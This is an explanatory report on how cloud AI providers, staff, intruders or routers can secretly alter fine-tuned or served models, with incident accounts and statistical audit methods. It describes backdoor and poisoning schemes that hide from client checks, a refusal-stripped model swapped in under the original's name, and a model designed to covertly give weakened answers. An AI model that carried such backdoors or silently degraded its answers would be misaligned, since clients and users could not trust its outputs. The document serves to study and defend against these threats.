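# Undetected changes to cloud AI services: how providers or intruders can alter training and served models, and the harm to users

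## What the client agrees with a provider, and what it can check

Cloud AI services let a company use a large AI model without owning the model or the machines that run it. The company, called the *client*, sends its own training examples to a provider, which adapts a model to them. The client then builds a product that sends questions to the model over the internet and receives answers. The *user* types into that product and acts on the answers. Neither the client nor the user can look inside the model. If the provider, one of its employees or an intruder trains the model on other data, trains it for less time than the client paid for, or answers with a different model, the client may have no record that would show it.

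Clients supply data and settings, but have no evidence that the model they receive, or its answers, came from the computation they ordered. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "visibility gap". The gap affects both training and serving, and closing it for only one is not enough, since a provider that trains a model faithfully can still serve a different one. A *deviation* is any departure from what the client and provider agreed about the base model, the data, the training settings, the finished model or the way the provider serves it.

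### One job, from dataset to screen

Suppose an insurance company wants an assistant to answer its customers' questions about claims. It starts from a *base model*, a general-purpose language model that someone else has trained at great expense. What the model has learned is stored in its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on the company's own examples, adjusting the weights to bring the model's answers closer to those the company wants.

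The client writes its examples into a file, one per line, each pairing a question with the answer the model should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. After uploading the file, the client receives an identifier, the file's size and a status. It can download the file later to confirm what the provider has stored, but only the provider can see what the training program reads.

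To start the job, the client names a base model, the file and a training method. It can also set *hyperparameters*, the settings of the training run. OpenAI's *Jobs*, the reference page for the service, lists three for this kind of training: the number of *epochs* (full passes through the data), the *batch size* (how many examples the software processes before each update of the weights) and a multiplier on the *learning rate* (how far each update moves the weights). If the client leaves any of these on "auto", the provider picks the value and so can hardly break an agreement about it. Even if the client sets all three, the provider still chooses the learning rate that the multiplier scales.

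While the job runs, the client sees its status ("queued", "running", "succeeded") and a series of measurements. The main one is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the example answers. A falling loss usually means that training is working. The client can have these figures forwarded to Weights & Biases, an outside charting tool, but they still come from the provider. The finished record gives the start and end times, the hyperparameters and the number of billable *tokens*, the word fragments in which language models read and write. In OpenAI's sample record, ten epochs come to 1,700 tokens, and the job finishes about 15 minutes after its creation. A client can check the billed number exactly by counting the tokens in its own file and multiplying by the number of epochs. This confirms that the bill matches the order, but not that the provider did the training.

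At the end of each epoch OpenAI saves a *checkpoint*, a full copy of the model's weights, and it keeps the last three. The client gets a model name that begins with "ft:" and can send questions to that model, but doesn't get the weights file. Some other providers let clients download the weights, and Nebius' *How to fine-tune your custom model* explains how to download the checkpoints. Jin and colleagues note that access to the weights makes verification strictly easier. A client with the file can at least run the model on its own machines. No provider offers weight downloads for proprietary models such as GPT and Gemini.

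The provider then deploys the model by loading the weights onto its servers and opening an *endpoint*, the network address at which it answers requests to a named model. It may also apply *quantization*, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory and cost, which can make the answers worse. When a customer of the insurer types a question, the client's software puts a *system prompt* in front of it, with standing instructions on tone, permitted subjects and when to hand over to a human. The provider's software arranges the instructions and the question in a *chat template*, a fixed layout of markers that separates one speaker's text from another's. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and *sampling* software uses these probabilities to draw one and add it to the text. This process repeats until the response is complete.

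The client controls only the system prompt and a few sampling parameters, such as the *temperature*, which sets how readily the software picks an unlikely token. It sees the returned text, the token counts and a field containing a model name. The user sees an answer with the insurer's branding. Only the provider can see the weights in memory, their precision, the template as the software applied it, and any text that somebody added or removed on the way.

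The *Shared Responsibility Model* from Nscale, a cloud company, uses a matrix to divide responsibilities between the client and the provider. The client is responsible for the content of its training data, the configuration of the job and the parameters of each request. Nscale is responsible for the base weights and their updates, the training and serving software, and the integrity of stored datasets, all of which the client has to take on trust.

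OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Models that clients have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Tessl (2026), a software vendor, lists Google's Gemini on Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock as managed alternatives, and Microsoft has extended fine-tuning of two GPT-4o models on its Foundry service. The choice among these services does not change what the client knows and what the provider knows.

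### What counts as agreed

A provider can only breach terms it has agreed to, and providers' own documents leave them more room to change a model than a client might expect, mostly because of how models are named.

A *pinned* name always refers to one fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every model ID, such as claude-opus-5, is pinned, so Anthropic does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing ID and releases each new version under a new one. Some of its older models also have *aliases*, short names that point to the most recent dated version. OpenAI also uses both pinned names and aliases. Its snapshots "lock in a specific version of the model", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and its *Changelog* records an alias, gpt-5.6, that routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol.

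Even when a client uses a pinned model ID, Anthropic reserves the right to change the system around the weights, including the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and the sampling logic. These updates occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. Anthropic advises clients who notice something odd on a previously stable ID to regard an infrastructure update as the most likely cause. This is probably sound advice, but a deviation would produce the same symptom, and the client cannot tell the two apart.

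Providers reassign other model names to new models by design. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a model under the name deepseek-v4-flash. According to its *Change Log*, DeepSeek moved the name on 31 July to a version with the same architecture and size but a new final stage of training. On 10 September it retired that version and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture, so clients still using the name were on their third model without having changed their code.

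DeepSeek announced all these steps, so none of them is a deviation. Announcing a change also gives users a chance to respond before it happens. DeepSeek (2026) gave notice that from 14 September all requests for another model, deepseek-v4-pro, would go to V4.1 Flash, at V4.1 Flash's prices. The company dropped the plan in response to user demand, which might not have arisen if it had made the switch silently.

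A provider can also disclose a change of model request by request. Anthropic's Fable models decline some requests, such as those that could help with cyberattacks, and another Claude model can often take over. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, clients who connect their own software have to opt in to this. The response names the model that produced it, so a client who asks for Fable 5 and gets Opus 4.8 can see the change, and a usage record lists each attempt. For about an hour afterwards, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute, and the response still names it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that in Anthropic's own apps switching is on by default, and that users see a notice and a label on the answer.

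Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a borderline case between open and hidden changes. Anthropic had arranged for the model to give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development, without telling the person who asked. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the disclosure consisted of one paragraph in a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety properties. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours, and the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Such requests now receive an open refusal with a category label. The original arrangement was disclosed to anyone who read the whole system card, but that was of no real use to a client wondering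 whether its own prompt had caused a poor answer.

A client may agree to lower numerical precision just by leaving a default setting unchanged. 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, gives a second-hand account, from the technology site MarkTechPost, of a setting at OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to other providers. The setting allows answers from quantized weights, which are stored at reduced precision. It is reportedly on by default, so a client who wants full precision has to know that it exists.

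According to the same report, lawyers usually class AI models as services rather than goods, so the ordinary warranty rules for products are hard to apply and the customer's protection depends mainly on the wording of the contract. American rules against deceptive practices might apply to a provider that discloses a substitution only deep in its documentation and sets defaults that disadvantage the customer.

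So a change that the provider has disclosed is not a deviation from the agreement, even if it badly disrupts the client's product. An undisclosed change may not be a deviation either. A contract that names a model but omits the precision arguably permits quantization, and Anthropic's terms for pinned names permit a new router. The distinction makes no difference to a user who gets a worse answer, but it determines whether the client has grounds to complain to the provider.

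### Who could depart from the agreement

Jin and colleagues assume a single adversary, a "misbehaving or compromised cloud provider" that may control all the software and machinery outside a small area of protected hardware. Assuming this worst case is right for designing a security system, but it is less suited to judging how likely a given deviation is, because it groups together people who want different things.

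A cost-cutting provider wants to deliver less than it bills for. It has full access to the stored data, the training run, the weights, the servers and the records that a suspicious client would consult. It gains most from changes that save computation across many clients, and little from planting hidden behaviour in one client's model. The risk to its reputation deters it, as does the number of staff who would have to know.

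Malicious employees may act out of a grievance, for money or for a foreign government. They can usually reach only part of the system, such as the data store or the serving machines, and they have to hide from their employer as well as from the client. They aren't trying to save their employer electricity, so the job takes the normal amount of time and the bill is correct.

An intruder with administrative access has the credentials of the provider's operators and can do most of what an employee can, though perhaps only until somebody notices the break-in. The intruder may want to spy, sabotage the service, or steer what a particular product tells its users. The client cannot tell the intruder's changes from the provider's own, and an honest provider may unknowingly keep vouching for a model it no longer controls.

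Routers and resellers sit between client and provider. A *router* passes each request on to one of several providers, and a reseller sells access that it has bought elsewhere. Neither needs to hold any model weights. Both can read and rewrite every question and answer, and choose where each question goes. They have an incentive to supply the cheapest passable answer, because they keep the difference between what it costs them and what the client pays. Switching models can also be the advertised service. 商傳媒 mentions a router from the software company Cursor that picks a model for each query and reportedly saved early testers 30 to 50 percent. The client's problem is contractual as well as technical, because a pinned model name is a promise by the company that issued it, and a client who buys through a middleman may have no contract with that company.

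### Five classes of deviation

Jin and colleagues designed a system for auditing providers. In an appendix, they sort the ways a provider could misbehave into five classes, three in training and two in serving. The list is not evidence that any provider does these things.

**Under-training** means doing less work than the client paid for, such as by running fewer epochs, shortening batches, skipping data, or departing from the agreed settings without saying so. In the paper's example, a client pays for 3 epochs over 100,000 examples and receives 1 epoch over 50,000 of them. Counting repeats, the model processes 50,000 examples instead of 3 × 100,000 = 300,000, so the provider does one sixth of the agreed work. With 16 examples per batch, that is 3,125 weight updates instead of 18,750.

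Such a model can be "good enough to pass rough checks", in the paper's words, and weaker on rare cases. If a fifth of the insurer's examples concern car accidents and one in a thousand concerns flooded cellars, the shortened run still shows the model car accidents some 10,000 times, which is plenty. It shows the model flooded cellars only about 50 times, when the client paid for 300. But more training is not always better, which helps a dishonest provider. OpenAI keeps the earlier checkpoints because a model can improve at first and then begin to memorise its examples (overfitting). A run that the provider cut short may therefore score as well as the full one on the client's test, or even better. The client has still paid for training it did not get, but whether its users are harmed depends on the data.

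In **substitution of the base model**, the provider starts from a weaker model than the agreed one, or switches to a cheaper one partway through. The cheaper model might be smaller, or *distilled*, meaning trained to imitate a larger model's answers. Fine-tuning makes the swap harder to spot because both models learn the client's tone and format from the same examples, and people notice these first when they try a new assistant.

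**Poisoning and backdoors** are changes to what the model learns. *Data poisoning* adds or alters training examples. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as an unusual phrase. Jin and colleagues imagine a malicious employee who adds backdoor examples to the training set and removes them once training is over. A client who then downloads the file and compares it with its own copy would miss the attack, because the file differed only during training. They claim that all five classes can be profitable for the provider. This is clear for under-training, but the profit from a backdoor more likely goes to an employee or an intruder.

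**Serving the wrong model** means that the provider trains the client's model properly but then answers requests with the untuned base model or a distilled copy of the tuned one. Undisclosed quantization fits best in this category, because the provider serves a cheaper version of the agreed model under the agreed name. A provider could also swap models only when demand is high or only for some of the traffic, and a single test by the client might miss this.

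**Fabricated or altered responses** require no change to the weights, so even a perfect inspection of the weights would not reveal them. To save computation, the provider might skip the model and return a stored or templated answer when a question resembles an earlier one. A malicious or compromised provider might edit answers to steer the client's decisions, spread misinformation or leak data. The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 come close to this class, and would arguably belong to it without that one paragraph in the system card.

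### Why clients miss them

The most obvious reason is that the client has no access to the weights. With them, it could compute a digital fingerprint of the file and compare it with one the provider had published beforehand, or run the same questions through its own copy and the endpoint. Without them, it has to rely on a *black-box test*, which uses only the answers the endpoint returns. Everything else the client has (the loss curve, the epoch count, the timestamps, the model's name in the response) is text written by the provider's software, so a dishonest provider could train for one epoch and report three.

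Answers also vary when nothing is wrong. Sampling involves chance, so the same question can bring different replies a minute apart. *Backward compatibility*, an older page from OpenAI's API reference, says that "model outputs are by their nature variable". A client therefore can't rely on one strange answer and has to compare scores over many questions. Suppose the insurer's assistant gets 90% of answers right and an undisclosed change lowers this to 87%. If the client tests it with 200 fresh questions before the change and 200 after, chance alone gives the difference between the two scores a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, which is larger than the drop. The client would need about 900 questions in each round for the drop to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Even that would show only that something had changed, and an infrastructure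 update might be the cause.

The client's choice of test questions also limits what it can detect. OpenAI recommends setting aside part of the training dataset as a test set, with roughly the same mix of inputs. This is good practice for measuring ordinary quality, but a competent attacker leaves the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs unchanged. If a trigger appears by accident in one request out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 questions has about a 1% chance of containing it, and the single bad answer would look like a stray mistake. A product that handles 100,000 requests a day will receive the same trigger about once a day. If the attacker picks a phrase that nobody writes by accident, the client's chance of testing it is close to zero, while the attacker can still use it at any time.

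## Reported incidents inside AI providers

In November 2026 an intruder replaced the model behind a commercial endpoint, and the provider published an account. Other providers have reported thefts, employees who changed a model's instructions without permission, and engineering mistakes that made answers worse. These accounts are the most direct evidence that deviations happen, because they come from people who could inspect the machines. But the companies have reputations to protect, and some accounts leave out facts a client would want to know.

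### A swapped model at Prime Intellect

Prime Intellect rents out computing power and serves *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. According to its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026*, an unauthorised party replaced a deployment of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a *refusal-stripped* (or "abliterated") copy, whose weights someone had edited so that it rarely declines harmful requests. The copy was in place for 53 hours and 11 minutes, from 01:24 UTC on 8 November until 06:35 UTC on 10 November.

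The intruder did not need to know how to strip a model of its refusals, because edited weights for this model were already public. The chat template, the serving configuration and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) stayed as they were. The copy answered under the original's name. Prime Intellect afterwards tried the modified weights on three standard collections of harmful requests:

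| Test | Requests | Original refused | Copy refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 (98%) | 1 (1%) |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 (97%) | 2 (0.6%) |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 (82.5%) | 0 |

Across the three sets combined, refusals fell from 600 to 3 out of 653. Prime Intellect found no effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, or on τ-bench, which tests how well a model helps simulated customers using software tools. A client that checked only whether its assistant still answered correctly and followed procedure would have seen no sign of the change.

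Checking refusals would have taken very little effort, because two requests would have been nearly conclusive. The original answered only 2 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, so the chance that it would answer two picked at random is about 1 in 5,000, compared with 98% for the copy. The insurer in the earlier example needed about 900 questions in each round to notice a three-point drop in accuracy. The client would have had to test at the right time, though. A daily check would have fallen within the 53 hours at least twice, but a weekly one had only about one chance in three. The advisory also refers to "a deployment" behind the endpoint. If other deployments shared the traffic, even a well-timed test might have reached an unaltered one.

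Prime Intellect contacted every affected customer and recommended that those who depended on the model's refusals review their outputs from the period. The public notice is dated 19 November, nine days after the substitution ended. The company does not log requests to its endpoints, which protects customers' privacy but meant that only customers who had kept their own copies of the answers could review them. The effect of the substitution on a customer's users depends largely on whether the customer had its own filters or relied on the model to refuse.

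The advisory leaves out how the intruder got in, how many requests the copy answered and who first noticed. It is also unclear whether Prime Intellect or the intruder ended the substitution. The company says it recovered every version of the intruder's "proxy" (a program that stands between the sender of a request and the server that answers it), examined the disks and memory of every machine involved, and holds records of the intruder's sessions. It found no sign that the intruder had recorded prompts or answers, taken any keys or reached other models. The intruder evidently revised the proxy, but the company has not disclosed what the proxy did.

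The intruder's motive is also unknown. Someone who only wanted an unrestricted model could have downloaded the same weights and rented a server. The intruder may have wanted free use of somebody else's hardware, but that doesn't obviously explain why they let the copy answer Prime Intellect's paying customers. The case shows that an outsider can serve the wrong model, the fourth of Jin and colleagues' five deviations, on a live commercial service for more than two days. It also shows that looking for models that need less computation isn't enough, because the copy had the same design and size as the original.

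### Theft at Fireworks, and what it might have allowed

Fireworks AI fine-tunes and serves models, so an intruder might reach both a client's training data and its finished model. The company suffered two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers and hired Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, to investigate.

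Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. The intruders had stolen internal credentials and used them to read *secrets*, the passwords and keys that let one program log in to another. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the company's bulletin, a small number of customers had stored these secrets for evaluation jobs. On 9 October Fireworks announced that someone had accessed keys, but that it saw no sign of leaked account or model data.

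The second breach began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they went through that provider to reach the machines and, according to the bulletin, "run an unauthorized workload". Fireworks detected them the same day. They had reached billing records and descriptions of customers' resources. For a few customers, they had also reached secrets, parts of datasets and incomplete model weights. According to 杨's summary of the bulletin, Fireworks found no evidence that prompts, outputs or other traffic from its inference service had leaked, and it has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

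The theft is proven, but it does not establish whether the intruders could have tampered with a client's model. Being able to read a dataset does not necessarily mean being able to change it. An altered dataset does harm only if a training job later reads it, and altered weights do harm only if somebody continues training from them or puts them into service. Incomplete weights on a development machine would have to go through further steps before reaching a customer's endpoint.

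The intruders' motive is also evidence against tampering. Fireworks attributes the attack to a well-known, financially motivated group and places it in a wave of "LLMJacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it. Greig quotes Google's threat researchers and its incident-response firm, Mandiant, who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. A criminal reselling access to a model has good reason to leave it working normally. But motive is weak evidence about any particular file. To rule out tampering, somebody has to compare the stored data and weights with copies made before the break-in.

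A client that has kept its original training file can do part of this by downloading the stored version and comparing the two. After the breaches, however, Fireworks temporarily switched off self-service uploads and downloads of datasets for batch inference and training. This was a sensible way to stop further theft, but it also kept clients from making the comparison when they had most reason to.

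The theft from Fireworks led to an alteration at one of its clients, the software company Cursor. According to Cursor's account in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records left by AI coding agents, and some of these records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The intruders used the credentials to place a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the cache of Cursor's extension marketplace. They altered software, not a model's weights or training data, but they needed only a few stolen credentials to go from reading one company's files to changing what another company distributed.

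According to David, Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. The attacker entered it with Fireworks' valid credentials and read data from drivers' licences. Uber's alerts never went off, because an alarm cannot distinguish an intruder using those credentials from the provider.

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives a timeline that shows how slowly a client may learn the facts of a breach. Notion, which makes workplace software, had used Fireworks to serve open-weight models and to classify customers' conversations with its AI assistant for a feature called Insights. According to the timeline, Fireworks first contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November, nine days after detecting the second breach, about data that turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks.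 On 6 November Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have accessed customer data after all, and on 8 November it confirmed which dataset they had reached. The dataset contained chat transcripts, most of which had no label linking them to a person or workspace. The incident affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

Notion responded quickly at each step, but it could act only on what Fireworks told it. It identified the stolen transcripts by analysing a dataset that Fireworks provided. If the intruders had changed the open-weight models that Fireworks served to Notion's customers, Notion would presumably have depended on Fireworks just as much to discover the change.

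Hugging Face runs the best-known public library of models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system carried out a break-in at the company in July from beginning to end. The attackers reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Outsiders can check part of this claim, because anyone with an earlier copy of the public files can compare it with the current one. Clients of a provider that keeps its weights private can't make this comparison because they have no copy of the weights.

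### Two million planted secrets

Providers can report only the incidents they notice. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes the results of a search by the industrial security company Dragos for breaches that providers had missed. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing secrets planted as bait. The secrets were unique web links and credentials, including working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who opened a link or tried a key revealed which prompt they had read.

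*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that intruders had breached three hosting providers, the earliest in mid-July, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems as the planted secrets, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those requests too.

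The largest breach involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in exactly one request to one provider, during a few short periods in late October, and the attacker stole every request from those periods. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic where it first arrived. The attacker tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and attempted to add new users. A single rented server used secrets from two of the three providers, so one attacker appears to have been inside both at once.

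An attacker who can copy requests as they arrive is close to where the requests could be changed, but may need only a duplicate of the traffic to copy them. The test shows that an intruder can stay inside an AI provider for months without the provider noticing, but it does not show that these intruders changed a prompt or an answer. Using stolen keys is also far easier to detect than changing a few answers.

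Dragos also found deviations that involved no break-in. On one online marketplace for AI inference, sellers who appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections offered models at the lowest prices and recorded the requests they received. One of them, using a Mac on home broadband in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed login attempts by hand. The same person tried a planted key that had reached the marketplace through a router, which had been forwarding part of its traffic there. According to The Hacker News, no customer knew about this forwarding, and the router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. The router's customers may have received answers from a stranger they had no contract with, who could run any model they chose.

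Dragos traced about 2,000 routes that requests take through such services and came across several hundred systems it could not identify. The clearest alteration it found was by one seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. That is roughly a page and a half of text, many times longer than a typical customer's question, and the model processes it along with the client's own instructions. The published accounts do not include what the text contains or how long the practice had gone on. The text could be harmless formatting or instructions about what the model should recommend.

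A client might detect such an addition from its bill. If the insurer sends 200 tokens and the usage record shows 1,200, someone has added the other 1,000. But a seller who wanted to hide the addition could report only 200 and pay for the rest itself.

A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the links from more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models between July and October. It did so for about two thirds of the prompts marked *Zero Data Retention*, a setting under which the provider should not store a prompt after processing it. The same automated visitor also opened links from prompts that Dragos sent to American companies hosting the lab's models, so choosing an American host apparently did not keep a client's data away from the lab. In another case, somebody posted a secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt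 containing it. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters, so whoever posted it had a stored copy of the whole prompt.

These departures from the providers' promises about data leave the model and its answers unchanged, so even a perfect black-box test of the answers would miss them. A planted secret can expose someone who reads the data, but only if they act on what they find, and it can't detect a substitution. Dragos' results would not include an intruder who collected the prompts and never tried a key, so three breaches is a minimum for the services Dragos tested. It isn't an industry rate, because the team chose widely used services rather than a random sample.

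On 22 November, the router OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints. The researchers had flagged some of these endpoints, and OpenRouter included the others as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself and that it had notified all potentially affected customers. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), it is adapting Dragos' method for continuous testing, and the endpoints must pass a check to regain their status. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers. They may or may not be the three that Dragos found breached, because OpenRouter was also responding to providers that appeared to be ignoring their own data policies. A client that buys directly from a provider still cannot tell whether that provider is one of those removed.

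### Changes by the company's own staff

An employee can alter a model's behaviour by editing its system prompt, without changing its weights. This happened at least twice in 2025 at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In February, users got Grok to display its system prompt, which included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction, and Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking for approval.

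The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone modified the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which made this change easier to notice than the first. In a statement the next day, xAI said that the modification directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, that it broke company policy, and that whoever made it had bypassed the usual review. It did not name the person or say exactly when the change ended, though the strange answers stopped within about a day. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

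Users noticed both changes before xAI said anything about them. Grok replies in public, so thousands of people could compare its answers, and the May instruction was so clumsy that it surfaced in conversations about other subjects. Someone with the same access could instruct an insurer's assistant to mention one repair company slightly more often in private chats about car accidents, and customers would be far less likely to notice. Reviewing changes offers some protection, but somebody bypassed xAI's existing review process in May.

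Approved changes can also go wrong, and to users the result can look much like sabotage. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI traced them to an update to the software around the model and said the underlying language model was not the cause. The update was active for 16 hours.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the most detailed account of a provider accidentally degrading its own service. It describes three overlapping bugs in August and early September 2025, none of which involved a change to the model's weights.

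The first bug began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one, so some users had repeated problems while others saw none. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic started rolling out a fix on 4 September.

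The second bug came from a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer, so the reply to an English question might include a few Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious error. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week. The third bug was in the step that selects the most probable next tokens. An update on 25 August exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's AI chips, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected other models.

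Users complained before Anthropic understood what was wrong. The company's tests had missed the loss of quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about, and the three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different machines. Anthropic denied some users' suspicions, stating that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

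Clients had little chance of detecting the first bug by testing during its early weeks. If every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, which is far worse than what happened, an assistant that normally gets 90% of answers right would have lost about 0.7 percentage points. To detect that loss by the standard used for the insurer's three-point drop, a client would have needed about 14,000 questions in each round of testing. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own machines, took about a month to find the cause.

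### How many changes go unreported

A change becomes public only if somebody notices it, traces it to its cause and decides to publish. If providers notice a third of all changes and publish half of those, there are six changes for every report. If they notice a tenth and publish a fifth of those, there are fifty. Nobody knows either fraction, so we can't tell from one published case of substituted weights whether it is the only one or such cases are fairly common.

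Of the results here, only Dragos' bears on the first fraction. It is discouraging because three providers had intruders and none of them knew. It somewhat overstates the problem, though, because a test that looks for stolen secrets will seldom detect intrusions that a provider ends within an hour.

The law often requires a company to tell people when it loses their personal data, which probably helps to explain why several Fireworks clients sent notices after a theft there. An intruder who swaps a model without taking data may not trigger any such duty. Prime Intellect found no leak and published its advisory anyway, but the page's code includes an instruction for search engines not to list it. This may be only a default setting, but a client that heard a rumour and searched for the advisory could easily miss it.

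The reports are also biased in where they place the blame. Companies have blamed intruders, a supplier's weak security, employees who broke the rules, and bugs. In none of these cases did a provider admit that it trained for one epoch and billed for three, or that it served a cheaper model to save money. A provider that did so on purpose would be very unlikely to disclose it, so the lack of confessions is hardly evidence either way. Evidence of deliberate changes has to come from a whistleblower or from someone testing the service from outside, who cannot count on the provider's help. The thieves in Dragos' study gave themselves away when they tried the keys, but a provider that has quietly changed a model can profit without doing anything further that might expose it.

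## Audits of commercial endpoints

A client that suspects an unannounced change can compare the endpoint's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Since 2024, researchers have done this for dozens of commercial endpoints and found differences at many of them. It is harder to tell which differences result from such a change, because an honest provider's answers can also differ from the copy's.

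Asking a model what it is doesn't work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open-weight models questions such as "Who are you?" The models could name their family and developer, but they reliably answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or precision. Adding a one-line system prompt that identified the model as Meta's Llama usually made it give the wrong family as well.

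### How a comparison works

Most later work builds on a test from *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). The auditor running the test first chooses the prompts. In the main trials, these were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, with an instruction to continue the text.

The auditor then collects answers to each prompt, typically ten from the endpoint and ten from the trusted copy, with the same sampling settings. For an open-weight model, the trusted copy can be the published weights running on the auditor's own machine. For a proprietary model served by a reseller, it can be the developer's own endpoint.

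The next step is to measure the distance between the two sets of answers. The auditor needs a similarity score, *k*, for any two answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) then compares the similarity within each set with the similarity between the sets:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

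P is the trusted copy and Q is the endpoint. y and y′ are two answers from P, z and z′ are two answers from Q, and E is the average over many such pairs. The discrepancy is the average similarity of two trusted answers, plus the average similarity of two endpoint answers, minus twice the average similarity of one of each. If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, a mixed pair is on average as similar as any other pair, so the discrepancy is zero.

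Suppose the prompt is a request for a random number. The trusted copy returns 42 in 70% of cases and 37 in the rest, while the endpoint returns 42 in 40% of cases and 37 in the rest. Two trusted outputs match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two endpoint outputs with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and a trusted output and an endpoint output with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. The discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18.

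Finally, the auditor needs a threshold, because two batches of answers from the same model also differ a little by chance. One way to set it is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups, compute the discrepancy between the groups and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. These groups differ only by chance. If the auditor can accept a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the value that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The *power* of the test is the probability that it flags a real change. For a given number of answers, lowering the false-alarm rate raises the threshold and so reduces power.

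In trials with known alterations, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and *watermarking*, which leaves a hidden statistical mark in the text. It also detected one pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. But it had little power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Cai and colleagues had less success with the same method. Its power stayed below 20% against quantized copies of three smaller models. With a larger model, its power fell to about 5%, the false-alarm rate, when the provider used the quantized copy for only a fifth of the answers.

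### Llama endpoints in 2024

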